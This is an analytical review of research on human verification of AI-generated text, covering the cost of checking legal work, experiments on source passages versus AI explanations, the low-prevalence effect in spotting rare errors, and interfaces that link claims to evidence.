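The students reported the total minutes for each task, so the measured time included any checking they did. The registration lists no separate measure of checking, so the trial can't show how long it took or how thorough it was. The students had no judge or opposing lawyer to worry about, and some left invented material in their work, which shows that they had not looked up every source. The measured time savings therefore account only for the checking that students chose to do, which may be much less than a court filing needs.

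### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking AI output takes up most of the time that AI saves lawyers. Yuvaraj starts from the premise that a language model has no grasp of whether a statement is true, so any sentence may be false. Nobody can see how the model reached its answer, which makes it hard to tell which sentences to doubt. Because lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court and must stand by everything they submit, they have to check all of it, and more carefully for more important documents.

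Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible, though a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls the paradox a hypothesis and uses the Stanford error rates as evidence. Magesh and colleagues had similarly warned that a lawyer can either check every statement by hand and lose much of the promised efficiency, or skip the checks and neglect a professional duty.

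Austin (2026), in a blog post named after the paper *The Verification-Value Paradox*, defines net value as efficiency gains minus verification costs. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer 240 minutes without AI. With an assistant, she spends 30 minutes asking questions and reading a draft with 40 claims. Two are wrong, and replacing each takes 15 minutes. That leaves 180 minutes for checking before she loses time, or 4.5 minutes per claim.

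| How she checks the 40 claims | Checking | Total | Compared with 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a passage beside each claim, 2 minutes each | 80 min | 140 min | 100 min saved |
| Passage for 30 claims, full opinion for 10 at 12 minutes each | 180 min | 240 min | no difference |
| Full opinion for all 40 claims | 480 min | 540 min | 300 min lost |

These figures are made up, and a firm can replace them with its own. With these figures, opening the full opinion for one claim in four is enough to use up the whole saving. A faster model would barely help, since the lawyer spends only 30 minutes getting the draft.

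Even if a more accurate model got all 40 claims right, the lawyer would save only the 30 minutes of repairs. She would still have to check every claim because she wouldn't know that they were correct. Software that checks citations could reduce this work if it reliably showed which claims need a person's attention. This is the best argument for Yuvaraj's view, and it holds even if the Stanford error rates are long out of date.

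The paper also predicts that checking time will grow in step with the time AI saves. This doesn't necessarily follow, because checking time depends on the number of claims and the minutes each one takes, and a faster model changes neither. The prediction would come true if lawyers used the extra speed to produce longer documents, which is a real possibility.

The last row of the table is also a little unfair to the assistant, because a lawyer who wrote the memo in four hours can't have read 40 opinions at 12 minutes each. If every opinion must be read in full, the memo takes far longer without AI too. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* has a similar problem. It uses a hypothetical in which an AI replaces ten hours of research and produces 25 citations, which could then take eight hours or more to check, or about 19 minutes each. But the lawyer would have spent much of the original ten hours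 reading the same cases. Reading them afterwards is extra work only if the lawyer would not have read them otherwise.

In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of time and that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos. The practitioner adds that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied that a reader can spend a long time searching for an invented case. Textbooks and citation indexes don't cause that problem. Neither side gives figures for how long the checking takes.

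The trial measured total time, including the students' own checking. Savings of 14 to 37 percent on a four-hour task come to between 34 and 89 minutes, and the grades also improved. This is good evidence against the claim that AI's net value is usually negligible. But if checking to the standard of a court filing would take another hour and a half, the time saved disappears and only the better quality remains. The need for checking also depends on the task, since a non-disclosure agreement or an email to a client may cite no cases. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) scales checking to the stakes, with light checking for minor tasks and heavy checking for core legal work.

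This arithmetic doesn't account for omissions. Williams points out that the only way to find a case the assistant missed is to redo the research. If the lawyer has to be sure that nothing is missing, checking takes about as long as the original work, so the assistant saves no time. Magesh and colleagues suggest using the assistants as the first step of research, not as the final authority. The lawyer then starts from the assistant's list of cases, reads them as she would have anyway, and keeps looking for others.

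## An experiment comparing source passages, full documents and AI explanations

Unlike the trial with law students, an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, timed the checking itself and recorded which errors people caught. The 162 participants, who were members of the public, each judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could consult the whole article, a third saw three passages from it, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

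The group given AI explanations worked fastest and missed the most errors. Its overall accuracy was close to that of the other two groups, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the missed errors.

### How the experiment worked

The three articles came from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Each described efforts to save a threatened animal, and one was about the capercaillie, a large grouse that lives in Scotland. GPT-OSS:20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, filled in five fields for each article: the location of the study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

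All 15 answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write a "plausible but incorrect" version of each. The wrong versions put the capercaillie study in Alberta, Canada, and replaced its motion-activated cameras with drones. Participants saw a mix of accurate and wrong answers and clicked a tick or a cross beside each.

The passage group saw the three paragraphs that BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, ranked highest for the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

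Participants in the explanation group were told that a different AI had checked the answer and written the explanation. In fact the same model wrote both the answer and the explanation, and the researchers prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Sometimes it instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The other explanations defended the answer.

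| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Compared with the full article, source passages cut the time per answer by 28 percent and AI explanations cut it by 45 percent. Both groups also found the task less taxing. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups, including the one that missed the most errors, were equally confident, at a little over 4 out of 5.

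### Working out how many errors each group missed

The paper prints accuracy and acceptance for each group, but not the detection rate or the false rejection rate. A little algebra gives both.

Take 100 answers judged by the passage group, 30 of them wrong and 70 correct. The group accepted 64.7. If *m* of those were wrong answers, the group accepted 64.7 − *m* correct answers and rejected 30 − *m* wrong ones. These are all the judgements it got right, and its accuracy puts their total at 83.1:

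(64.7 − *m*) + (30 − *m*) = 83.1

So *m* is 5.8, which means the group caught 24.2 of the 30 wrong answers, a detection rate of 81 percent. It accepted 58.9 of the 70 correct answers and rejected the other 11.1, a false rejection rate of 16 percent. For the other groups, *m* is also (acceptance + 30 − accuracy) / 2.

| Out of 100 answers | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
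| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Detection rate | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False rejection rate | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

These rates are approximate because they come from group averages, and the 30 percent share of wrong answers was also an average. If the true share was 27 or 33 percent, the detection rates would change by three or four points at most.

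The paper charts accuracy on the wrong answers without printing the values, but its statistical tests agree in direction with the calculation. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group, though the text misprints the second comparison as the explanation group against itself. If the gaps are really 33 and 40 percentage points, one standard deviation is between 23 and 28 points, which is believable for people who saw only four or five wrong answers each.

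Accuracy hid the difference because it counts both kinds of mistake alike. The explanation group missed 12 more errors per 100 answers than the passage group but rejected 10 fewer correct ones, so their accuracy differed by 2.3 points. In legal or compliance work, a correct claim that a reviewer rejects gets a second look, but a wrong claim that a reviewer accepts goes to the judge or the client.

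A sensible acceptance rate can also mislead. The full-article group accepted 71.5 percent of the answers, almost exactly the share that were correct, but it accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

Accuracy would be even more misleading in a document with fewer errors. Suppose only five claims in 100 are wrong and each group keeps the same detection and false rejection rates. The explanation group would score 95 percent, the full-article group 90 percent and the passage group 84 percent. Explanations would look like the best choice, even though the group using them would miss three of the five errors.

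*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. The tool is worth using only if dealing with a missed error takes less time than the result. Explanations saved 7.6 seconds per answer compared with passages but let through 12 more errors per 100 answers, so they are worth using only if a missed error takes less than about 63 seconds to deal with. The passage group also rejected more correct answers. If rechecking each of those took 46 seconds, the limit would rise to about 100 seconds, still far less than it takes to withdraw and correct a court filing. The paper's times cover only correct judgements, so these figures are rough.

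Irons and colleagues attribute the result to which part of the task each kind of help took over. The passages saved people the work of finding evidence but left the decision to them, while the explanations came with a verdict. People did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the passages. However, those given explanations put more trust in the AI that had written the answers, and people with more of this trust accepted more answers. Trust may have led people to accept more answers, but someone who has just approved thirteen answers out of fifteen may also conclude that the AI is good.

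The one-sided prompt probably made the explanations more harmful. They might do less harm if the model were told to look for contradictions or to give the case for and against an answer, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing. But the explanations may have pointed out some of the errors that the explanation group caught.

### Answers that draw on several paragraphs

The researchers also divided the five fields into two kinds. A single sentence can be enough to identify a study's location or the technology it used. The other three fields, which cover the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions, are lists or summaries that draw on several parts of an article.

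The three groups judged the short answers about equally well. All of them did worse on the lists and summaries, where the group with the full article did best. It was clearly ahead of the explanation group, but its lead over the passage group could be due to chance. The explanation group accepted far more of these longer answers than the other groups, and the passage group accepted fewer than the full-article group. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

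The researchers suspect that people in the passage group rejected answers they could not confirm. For example, one wrong answer listed logging, road traffic and feral pigs as threats to the capercaillie. Someone with the whole article can see that it never mentions feral pigs, but someone with only three paragraphs cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or the search missed the right paragraph. Readers also cannot confirm a correct list when the three paragraphs cover only some of its items.

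Contract summaries contain many sentences of this kind. "The supplier can end the contract for late payment, insolvency or a change of ownership" may rest on three clauses many pages apart. Splitting it into three claims, each with its own passage, would turn one hard judgement into three easy ones, although Irons and colleagues did not test this. The reader would still not see a fourth ground that the summary leaves out. An earlier study they cite found that people working from excerpts were faster than people searching the full text but missed more key information.

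### Lay readers and short articles

The participants were Americans recruited online at $12 an hour, and they faced no penalty for missing an error. A lawyer who signs a brief has more to lose and knows what a contract or court opinion normally looks like. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals might be less inclined to accept an explanation.

Studies of doctors suggest that expertise only partly protects against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, the same 30 percent as in the CSIRO study. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,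 the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Neither experiment compared source passages with AI explanations or involved lawyers or analysts.

The articles were also short and easy to read. At 33 seconds per passage, the lawyer in the earlier example would check her 40 claims in 22 minutes instead of the 80 she had allowed, but a passage from a court opinion or loan agreement takes longer to understand. Searching a ninety-page contract also takes far longer than searching a news article, so passages would probably save more time in legal work than they did in the experiment.

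Each participant had only one kind of support. The passage group rejected 16 percent of correct answers, and some of those rejections may have been guesses, because participants could not open the article and had to choose between a tick and a cross. A reviewer who can start with the passage and open the document when necessary might do better than any of the three groups.

The researchers excluded any article for which a participant had not opened the supporting material, and they replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. That makes sense in a study of how people use evidence, but it leaves out reviewers like Larry Mason, who signed the Chicago housing brief without reading its cases. The wrong answers were also often wrong in every detail, like one that moved a study from Scotland to Canada, so they would be easier to spot than a single changed detail such as a notice period.

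### How people miss rare errors

Errors may also have been easier to catch in the experiment because there were so many of them. In many searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. A tool appeared in 50, 10 or 1 percent of the images. At 1 percent, each of the 12 volunteers searched 2,000 images that contained about 20 tools. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also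 miss more targets when targets are rare.

The usual explanation relies on signal detection theory, which splits a yes-or-no judgement into sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion, or how much evidence the person needs before saying a target is present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rare targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity but made people much more reluctant to say "present". The smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the average shift is probably too high.

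The same theory applies to the CSIRO groups if a wrong answer is treated as the target and a rejection as a "present" response. Using the calculated rates, sensitivity is 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The criterion, in the same order, is 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2. The explanations apparently had little effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but made them much less willing to reject anything. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages rather than each person's score. If it is about right, explanations make reviewers less willing to reject answers, as rare errors do.

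Psychologists have also proposed simpler causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets get into the habit of answering quickly, often know at once that they have missed one, and catch the mistake when they can correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An undo button would help with haste and shorter sessions might help with wandering attention, and both are easy to add.

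Classifying one item at a time is closer to reading a claim beside a passage than searching an image is. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells.

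A majority vote of seven students did even worse than one student on the cancerous cells. Voting helps when each voter is right more often than not, but here each was slightly more likely to be wrong, so adding voters made a wrong result more likely. Reviewers checking for rare errors have the same problem if a majority can pass a claim. If one rejection were enough to send a claim back, three reviewers who each miss 51 percent of errors would together miss only 13 percent, provided that their mistakes are independent. They would also send back more correct claims.

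### Rare errors in AI output

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people overlook an AI's mistakes when it makes few of them. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as a T, and was right between 50 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the group.

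When the AI boxed the wrong shape, people could see the mistake by looking inside the box. They almost always saw it when the AI was right half the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95 percent of the time. However, each person in the 95 percent group saw only two wrong boxes, and a follow-up with AIs that were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time found a drop too small to rule out chance. The lack of feedback may also have reduced the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect is weaker when people don't get feedback after every judgement.

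People did much worse when the AI left a T unmarked. They found fewer than 70 percent of these Ts, which was worse than people who searched without AI. In side-by-side review, a wrongly boxed shape resembles a misgrounded citation, where the reviewer has something on the screen to examine, while an unmarked T resembles an omission.

Lijo's experiment used material much closer to an analyst's work, but the reviewer was another AI model. It checked drafts of short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the drafter's true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of the briefs. Lijo points out that this is not direct evidence about people. But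 it is a reason for a firm to be careful about what it tells reviewers, since a vendor's promise of "100% hallucination-free" citations is also a claim about the error rate.

Checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. In Lijo's model of a reviewer who weighs minutes of checking against the consequences of missed errors, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI is so good that checking isn't worth the time. In one example, Lijo assumes that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it. The best policy then lets an error through in 0.85 percent of drafts. The reviewer catches 92 percent of errors if 10 percent of drafts contain one, but only 58 percent if 2 percent do.

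If each missed error means a loss of 100 hours and 2 percent of drafts are wrong, the same formula gives a detection rate of 96 percent. A reviewer who catches little more than half of the rare errors may therefore be using time well when checking routine emails but neglecting a duty when checking court filings.

It is hard to get people to catch more rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

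Epping and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory, on an app where people label medical images in competitions. Twenty percent of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when only 20 percent did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced the misses.

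Firms could give reviewers of AI drafts the same kind of feedback by planting errors of every type they care about. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 different illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reviewers who often see wrong numbers may likewise miss a rare error, such as a citation to an overruled case.

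If 10 claims in a working queue of 500 are wrong, a firm would need to plant 480 more errors to make half of the queue wrong, which would nearly double the reading. The firm could instead start each session with a practice batch of 20 claims, half of them wrong, and show the answers immediately. The batch would take about 11 minutes at the passage group's speed, and nobody would have to remove planted errors from a client's document afterwards.

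## Four interfaces that tie each claim to its evidence

In the CSIRO experiment, people who worked from source passages still had to find the sentence that mattered in three paragraphs. Other researchers have built interfaces that point to something smaller, such as one cell of a table or one phrase on a web page. People checked at least some answers faster with SymGen, Highlighted Chain of Thought and PageGuide. They caught about as many errors with SymGen as without it, fewer with Highlighted Chain of Thought and more with PageGuide. PaperTrail made researchers trust a model less but did not lead them to edit its text more.

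### A table cell behind each figure

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, short for "symbolically grounded generation", a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The language model receives a table and instructions to write a cell's name instead of its value. A simple program then copies the cell's contents into the sentence. The reviewer sees ordinary text with the copied values highlighted. Holding the cursor over a value shows a label describing the cell and highlights the cell in the table beside the text.

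SymGen could expose the error in Nandula's example from the Bank of America report, where the model quoted the right row of the table but took the net change in derivatives from the wrong column. The model would write a cell name such as "derivatives, nine months to 30 September 2025", and the program would replace the name with 3,145 million. If the model named the neighbouring column, the sentence would contain minus 2,874 million, but the label would show that column's heading, so the reviewer could see a mistake they could not see from the quoted row alone.

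SymGen works only if someone has named the cells properly. The MIT researchers wrote the labels for their experiment by hand and found that SymGen did not work well when most of the data came as numbered lists. For a company filing, each name would need to include the reporting period and the unit.

The program prevents mistyped figures, but the model can still choose the wrong cell. The sentence then contains a genuine figure, and only the label shows the mistake. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, warns that a human checker may not notice. The model also writes the words around the figure. It could wrongly say that the change in derivatives was smaller than the year before, or that interest rates caused it, and the 3,145 million and its label would still be correct. The highlighting helps a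 little, because it marks only the text that came from the table.

The model can also write a formula that uses several cells, such as the sum of two quarters, and the program calculates the result. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the model can still choose the wrong formula. In one of the researchers' examples, it added 1 to the figures for no reason. It could also calculate a growth rate by dividing by the wrong year's revenue, though the reviewer could trace the rate to the two revenue figures. The links don't show whether the model left something out or whether the table is out of date.

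In the tests, three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99.5 percent of them correct. The simplest way to add references afterwards, searching the text for each value in the table, was right only 35 to 46 percent of the time, because a game's statistics fill more than 600 cells and the same number appears in many of them. Financial tables also repeat numbers, which is a good reason to have the model name the cell as it writes.

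The researchers also asked 32 questions about company data, such as how the operating margins of Google and Salesforce compare. GPT-4 answered 28 to 30 of them acceptably, with or without cell references. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 30 acceptable answers to 21 when it had to use references. Sometimes it cited the right figures and then named the wrong company as the highest. Both models are long out of date, but a reviewer should still compare the figures as well as confirm that each is genuine.

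The researchers tested the links on 60 participants recruited online. Each checked four summaries of basketball games against the statistics, two with links and two without. Each summary had an even chance of containing an error, which the researchers planted by swapping one reference for another whose value was no more than two away. Participants took 1.98 minutes per summary with the links and 2.50 minutes without them, or about 20 percent less time with the links. They found the errors equally often with and without the links.

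The links could have helped participants find swapped references, because a swapped reference comes with the wrong label. In a practice example, the text credited the basketball player Stephen Curry with 38 points, but the label on the 38 described his team's three-point shooting percentage. Anyone who read every label could have found such an error without looking at the table. About 72 percent of participants said the links made them more confident in their answers, although the links had not made participants any better at finding errors.

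### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

Highlighted Chain of Thought does something similar for text. A chain of thought is an answer that a model works out step by step. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) have the model repeat the question with tags around the facts it needs, then write its answer with matching tags around the parts that use those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The model learns the format from eight worked examples in its instructions.

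SymGen uses a program to copy the evidence, but here the model writes both the evidence and the answer, and it also chooses which phrases to highlight as matches.

The researchers asked 63 students to check ten answers each. Several language models wrote the answers, which covered arithmetic problems and questions about short texts. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted answers, while the others saw the same answers without highlights. Everyone had at most two minutes per answer.

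| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 55% | 72% |

The students with highlights were about a quarter faster and slightly better at recognising right answers, but they missed 45 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 28 percent for students without highlights.

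Scores varied a lot between students, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If each group had about half the students, the drop in the detection rate is roughly 2.6 times its standard error, which chance is unlikely to explain. The gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that highlights do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help people recognise right answers.

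Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise accuracy on a realistic mix of answers, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds whenever fewer than about one answer in four is wrong. If ten answers in 100 are wrong, students with highlights would judge about 81 correctly, compared with 78 for those without. But they would miss four or five of the ten errors instead of about three. As with the AI explanations in the CSIRO study, the more accurate group misses more errors.

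A likely reason is that a highlight shows that the answer used a fact, but not that it used it correctly. Suppose an answer about revenue growth highlights $80 million and $100 million, which both match the question, but gives the growth as 20 percent instead of 25. A reader who has matched the two figures may feel that the checking is finished and miss the mistake in the division.

### Evidence marked on the original page

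*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a Chrome extension from a team that includes some of the same researchers. It places the highlights on the web page itself instead of in the model's answer. The reviewer reads the answer in a side panel and clicks a reference, and the page scrolls to the highlighted evidence.

To make the links, the software numbers every visible element of the page, such as a heading, paragraph or button, and gives the model the list. For each factual claim, the model must give an element's number and the exact phrase that supports the claim. If the evidence is in a map or chart, the model draws boxes and arrows on a screenshot. As with Anthropic's Citations feature, the reviewer always sees a real passage, but it can be the wrong one. In a separate test on multi-page tasks, fewer than half of the pieces of evidence the model marked matched those the researchers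 had chosen.

In the experiment, 92 students each judged eight of the software's answers or completed tasks, four with the highlights on and four with them off. Some tasks involved a single crowded page, such as a transit timetable. Others required the software to go through several websites, for example to find a product and add it to a shopping cart. Students had up to three minutes to judge each result.

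| | Highlights on | Highlights off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on right answers | 86% | 71% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 70% | 60% |
| Time for right answers | 71 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Time for wrong answers | 77 seconds | 76 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 77 percent. Students caught more errors without spending longer on them, and saved time only on correct answers. That makes sense, because a person can accept a claim as soon as the evidence confirms it, but may want to look around the page after seeing a mismatch before rejecting the answer.

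The paper also gives overall times of 73 seconds without highlights and 67 seconds with them. These can't be simple averages of the times in the table, because each is shorter than the table's times for both right and wrong answers. The size of the overall saving is therefore uncertain, though the paper's statistical model gives a similar estimate of 5.6 seconds.

Students' sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, doubled with PageGuide from about 0.8 to 1.6, according to the signal detection calculation used for the CSIRO groups. With Highlighted Chain of Thought, it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, and students also became less willing to reject an answer. Both calculations are as rough as the earlier one.

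The difference probably comes from how hard the evidence was to find. Students checking an arithmetic problem already had the whole question on the screen, so the highlights saved little searching and mostly offered reassurance. PageGuide's students had to search long, cluttered pages. On the single-page tasks, they judged 53 percent of answers correctly without highlights, barely better than chance, and 62 percent with them. They also scrolled less and selected less text with highlights, which suggests they were searching less.

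A ninety-page contract is more like the timetable than the arithmetic problem, so there is a case for marking the clause in the contract itself. The most relevant results for lawyers are those where the evidence was text rather than an image. Accuracy rose from 67 to 81 percent, but the average time stayed at 70 seconds. A firm that adopted this kind of highlighting might therefore check more accurately but no faster.

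In long documents, PageGuide can also put too many highlights on a dense page, and the highlights disappear when the user moves to another page. A claim about three ways to end a contract may need evidence from clauses in three places, and a reviewer would want to keep all of them in view.

### Less trust, but no more editing

SymGen, Highlighted Chain of Thought and PageGuide all start from what the model wrote, so they can't show what it left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, presented at the CHI 2026 conference) tries to show these omissions in answers to questions about scientific papers. It displays the answer beside a set of cards, teal for claims from the papers that the answer includes and red for relevant claims that it omits. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching card and greys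 out the rest of the answer, except for the supporting evidence. The software also flags evidence in the answer that doesn't resemble anything in the papers.

Most of this depends on a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before anyone asks a question, the model goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims, and a similarity search attaches sentences that may support them. When the user asks a question, one request to the model produces an answer and another splits it into claims. The software then picks the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question, and the model matches them with claims in the answer. The software shows any relevant claim without a match as a red card.

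A red card can show an omission only if the software found the omitted claim in the paper. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the software found 88 percent of the claims that human readers had marked, so an absence of red cards doesn't prove that the answer is complete.

The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critics. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and a more familiar interface for the other. The familiar interface linked sentences in the model's answers to passages from the papers, so the study compared PaperTrail with an ordinary form of side-by-side review.

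| | PaperTrail | Linked source passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Usability score | 4.48 | 5.05 |

Trust fell, but people left about as much of the draft unchanged. To measure how much they kept, the researchers counted the words each person added, removed or replaced, ignoring common words such as "the", then divided by the length of the longer version and subtracted the result from 1. For example, changing 40 words in a draft of 150, not counting common words, gives a score of 1 − 40/150, or 0.73. PaperTrail's lower usability score is probably not due to chance, but the differences in confidence and editing could be due to chance.

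The researchers think participants became more suspicious but lacked the time to act on it. They had asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per draft, and more than half mentioned the time limit in their comments. One said the time pressure had made them depend on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, which another participant called "excruciatingly slow". The panels were also cramped on a laptop, and learning to use them distracted participants from editing.

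The researchers offer other explanations too. People often fall back on quick judgements even when they know they should check, and nobody told the participants whether their edits had made the text more accurate. The detailed evidence may also have made the interface look trustworthy even as the model looked worse. Or PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, so the changes in their editing cancelled out. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

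Some participants may also have checked the claims properly and found nothing to correct. The edit score counts changed words, not corrected errors, so someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the same score as someone who checks nothing. The researchers had not planted any errors, so the scores can't distinguish between the two. With 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in editing.

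Of the 38 people who finished, the researchers excluded 12 for rushing without using the interface, typing gibberish or being put off by the delays. This is sensible in a study of how people use evidence, but a firm has to plan for reviewers who rush.

### Suspecting an error without rejecting it

People often leave sources unopened, even when they don't have to learn a difficult new interface. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to judge an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each piece of advice had three paragraphs, each with a button that opened its sources.

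Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about what they wanted. They opened an average of 1.1 sources per response, compared with 1.6 for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. People opened no sources for 54 percent of responses in one group and 63 percent in the other. When they opened any, they opened about three, roughly one per paragraph.

The participants had less reason to open the sources than a lawyer would. Every paragraph reported its sources accurately, and the planted errors broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, the assistant recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. The figures show how people behave when the sources are one click away, but not how many errors they miss by ignoring them.

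More worryingly, in a small pilot where 21 people each saw both kinds of error, six found the broken requirement and only one found the statement that contradicted its source. The second kind of error is close to a misgrounded citation. The researchers dropped it from the main experiment because so few people were likely to find it.

At the end of the main experiment, the researchers revealed the planted errors and asked people whether they had noticed them. Those who said they had spotted the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong and 92 percent for those who had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, but the difference in acceptance between those with a specific doubt and those with a vague one is large.

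This may help to explain the PaperTrail result. Trusting the model less doesn't tell an editor which sentence to change, so a comment like "this draft seems unreliable" is much less useful to a reviewer than "this clause says 60 days".

A warning from the model might at least get people to check the source. In Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people checked the source of a quiz answer 70 percent of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30 percent of the time when it didn't. Only six people took part, so the result needs testing in a larger experiment before anyone designs a review screen around it.

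### Spending five checks where they matter

*U-Lens*, from Tsinghua University in Beijing (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), marks the doubtful parts of a long answer and ranks them in a side panel, with the most likely errors at the top. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a question to another model. Sorting claims by risk in this way, known as triage, lets people spend their time on the most likely errors.

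U-Lens bases the ranking on estimates of whether each statement is true, not on a source document. It makes these estimates from signals such as the probability the model assigns to each word as it writes. The researchers trained the estimator on 7,059 statements from 150 answers. Another model had labelled each statement true or false with the help of web searches. A firm would need access to the model's signals, which a commercial assistant may not provide. A separate step looks for statements that seem to contradict each other.

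In the experiment, 18 people each checked two long answers for an imaginary teammate and could verify only five statements in each. They checked one answer with U-Lens and the other with labels from the same estimator that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. With U-Lens they finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8, and they spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that were already correct, compared with 1.75 with the labels. One participant said of the labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

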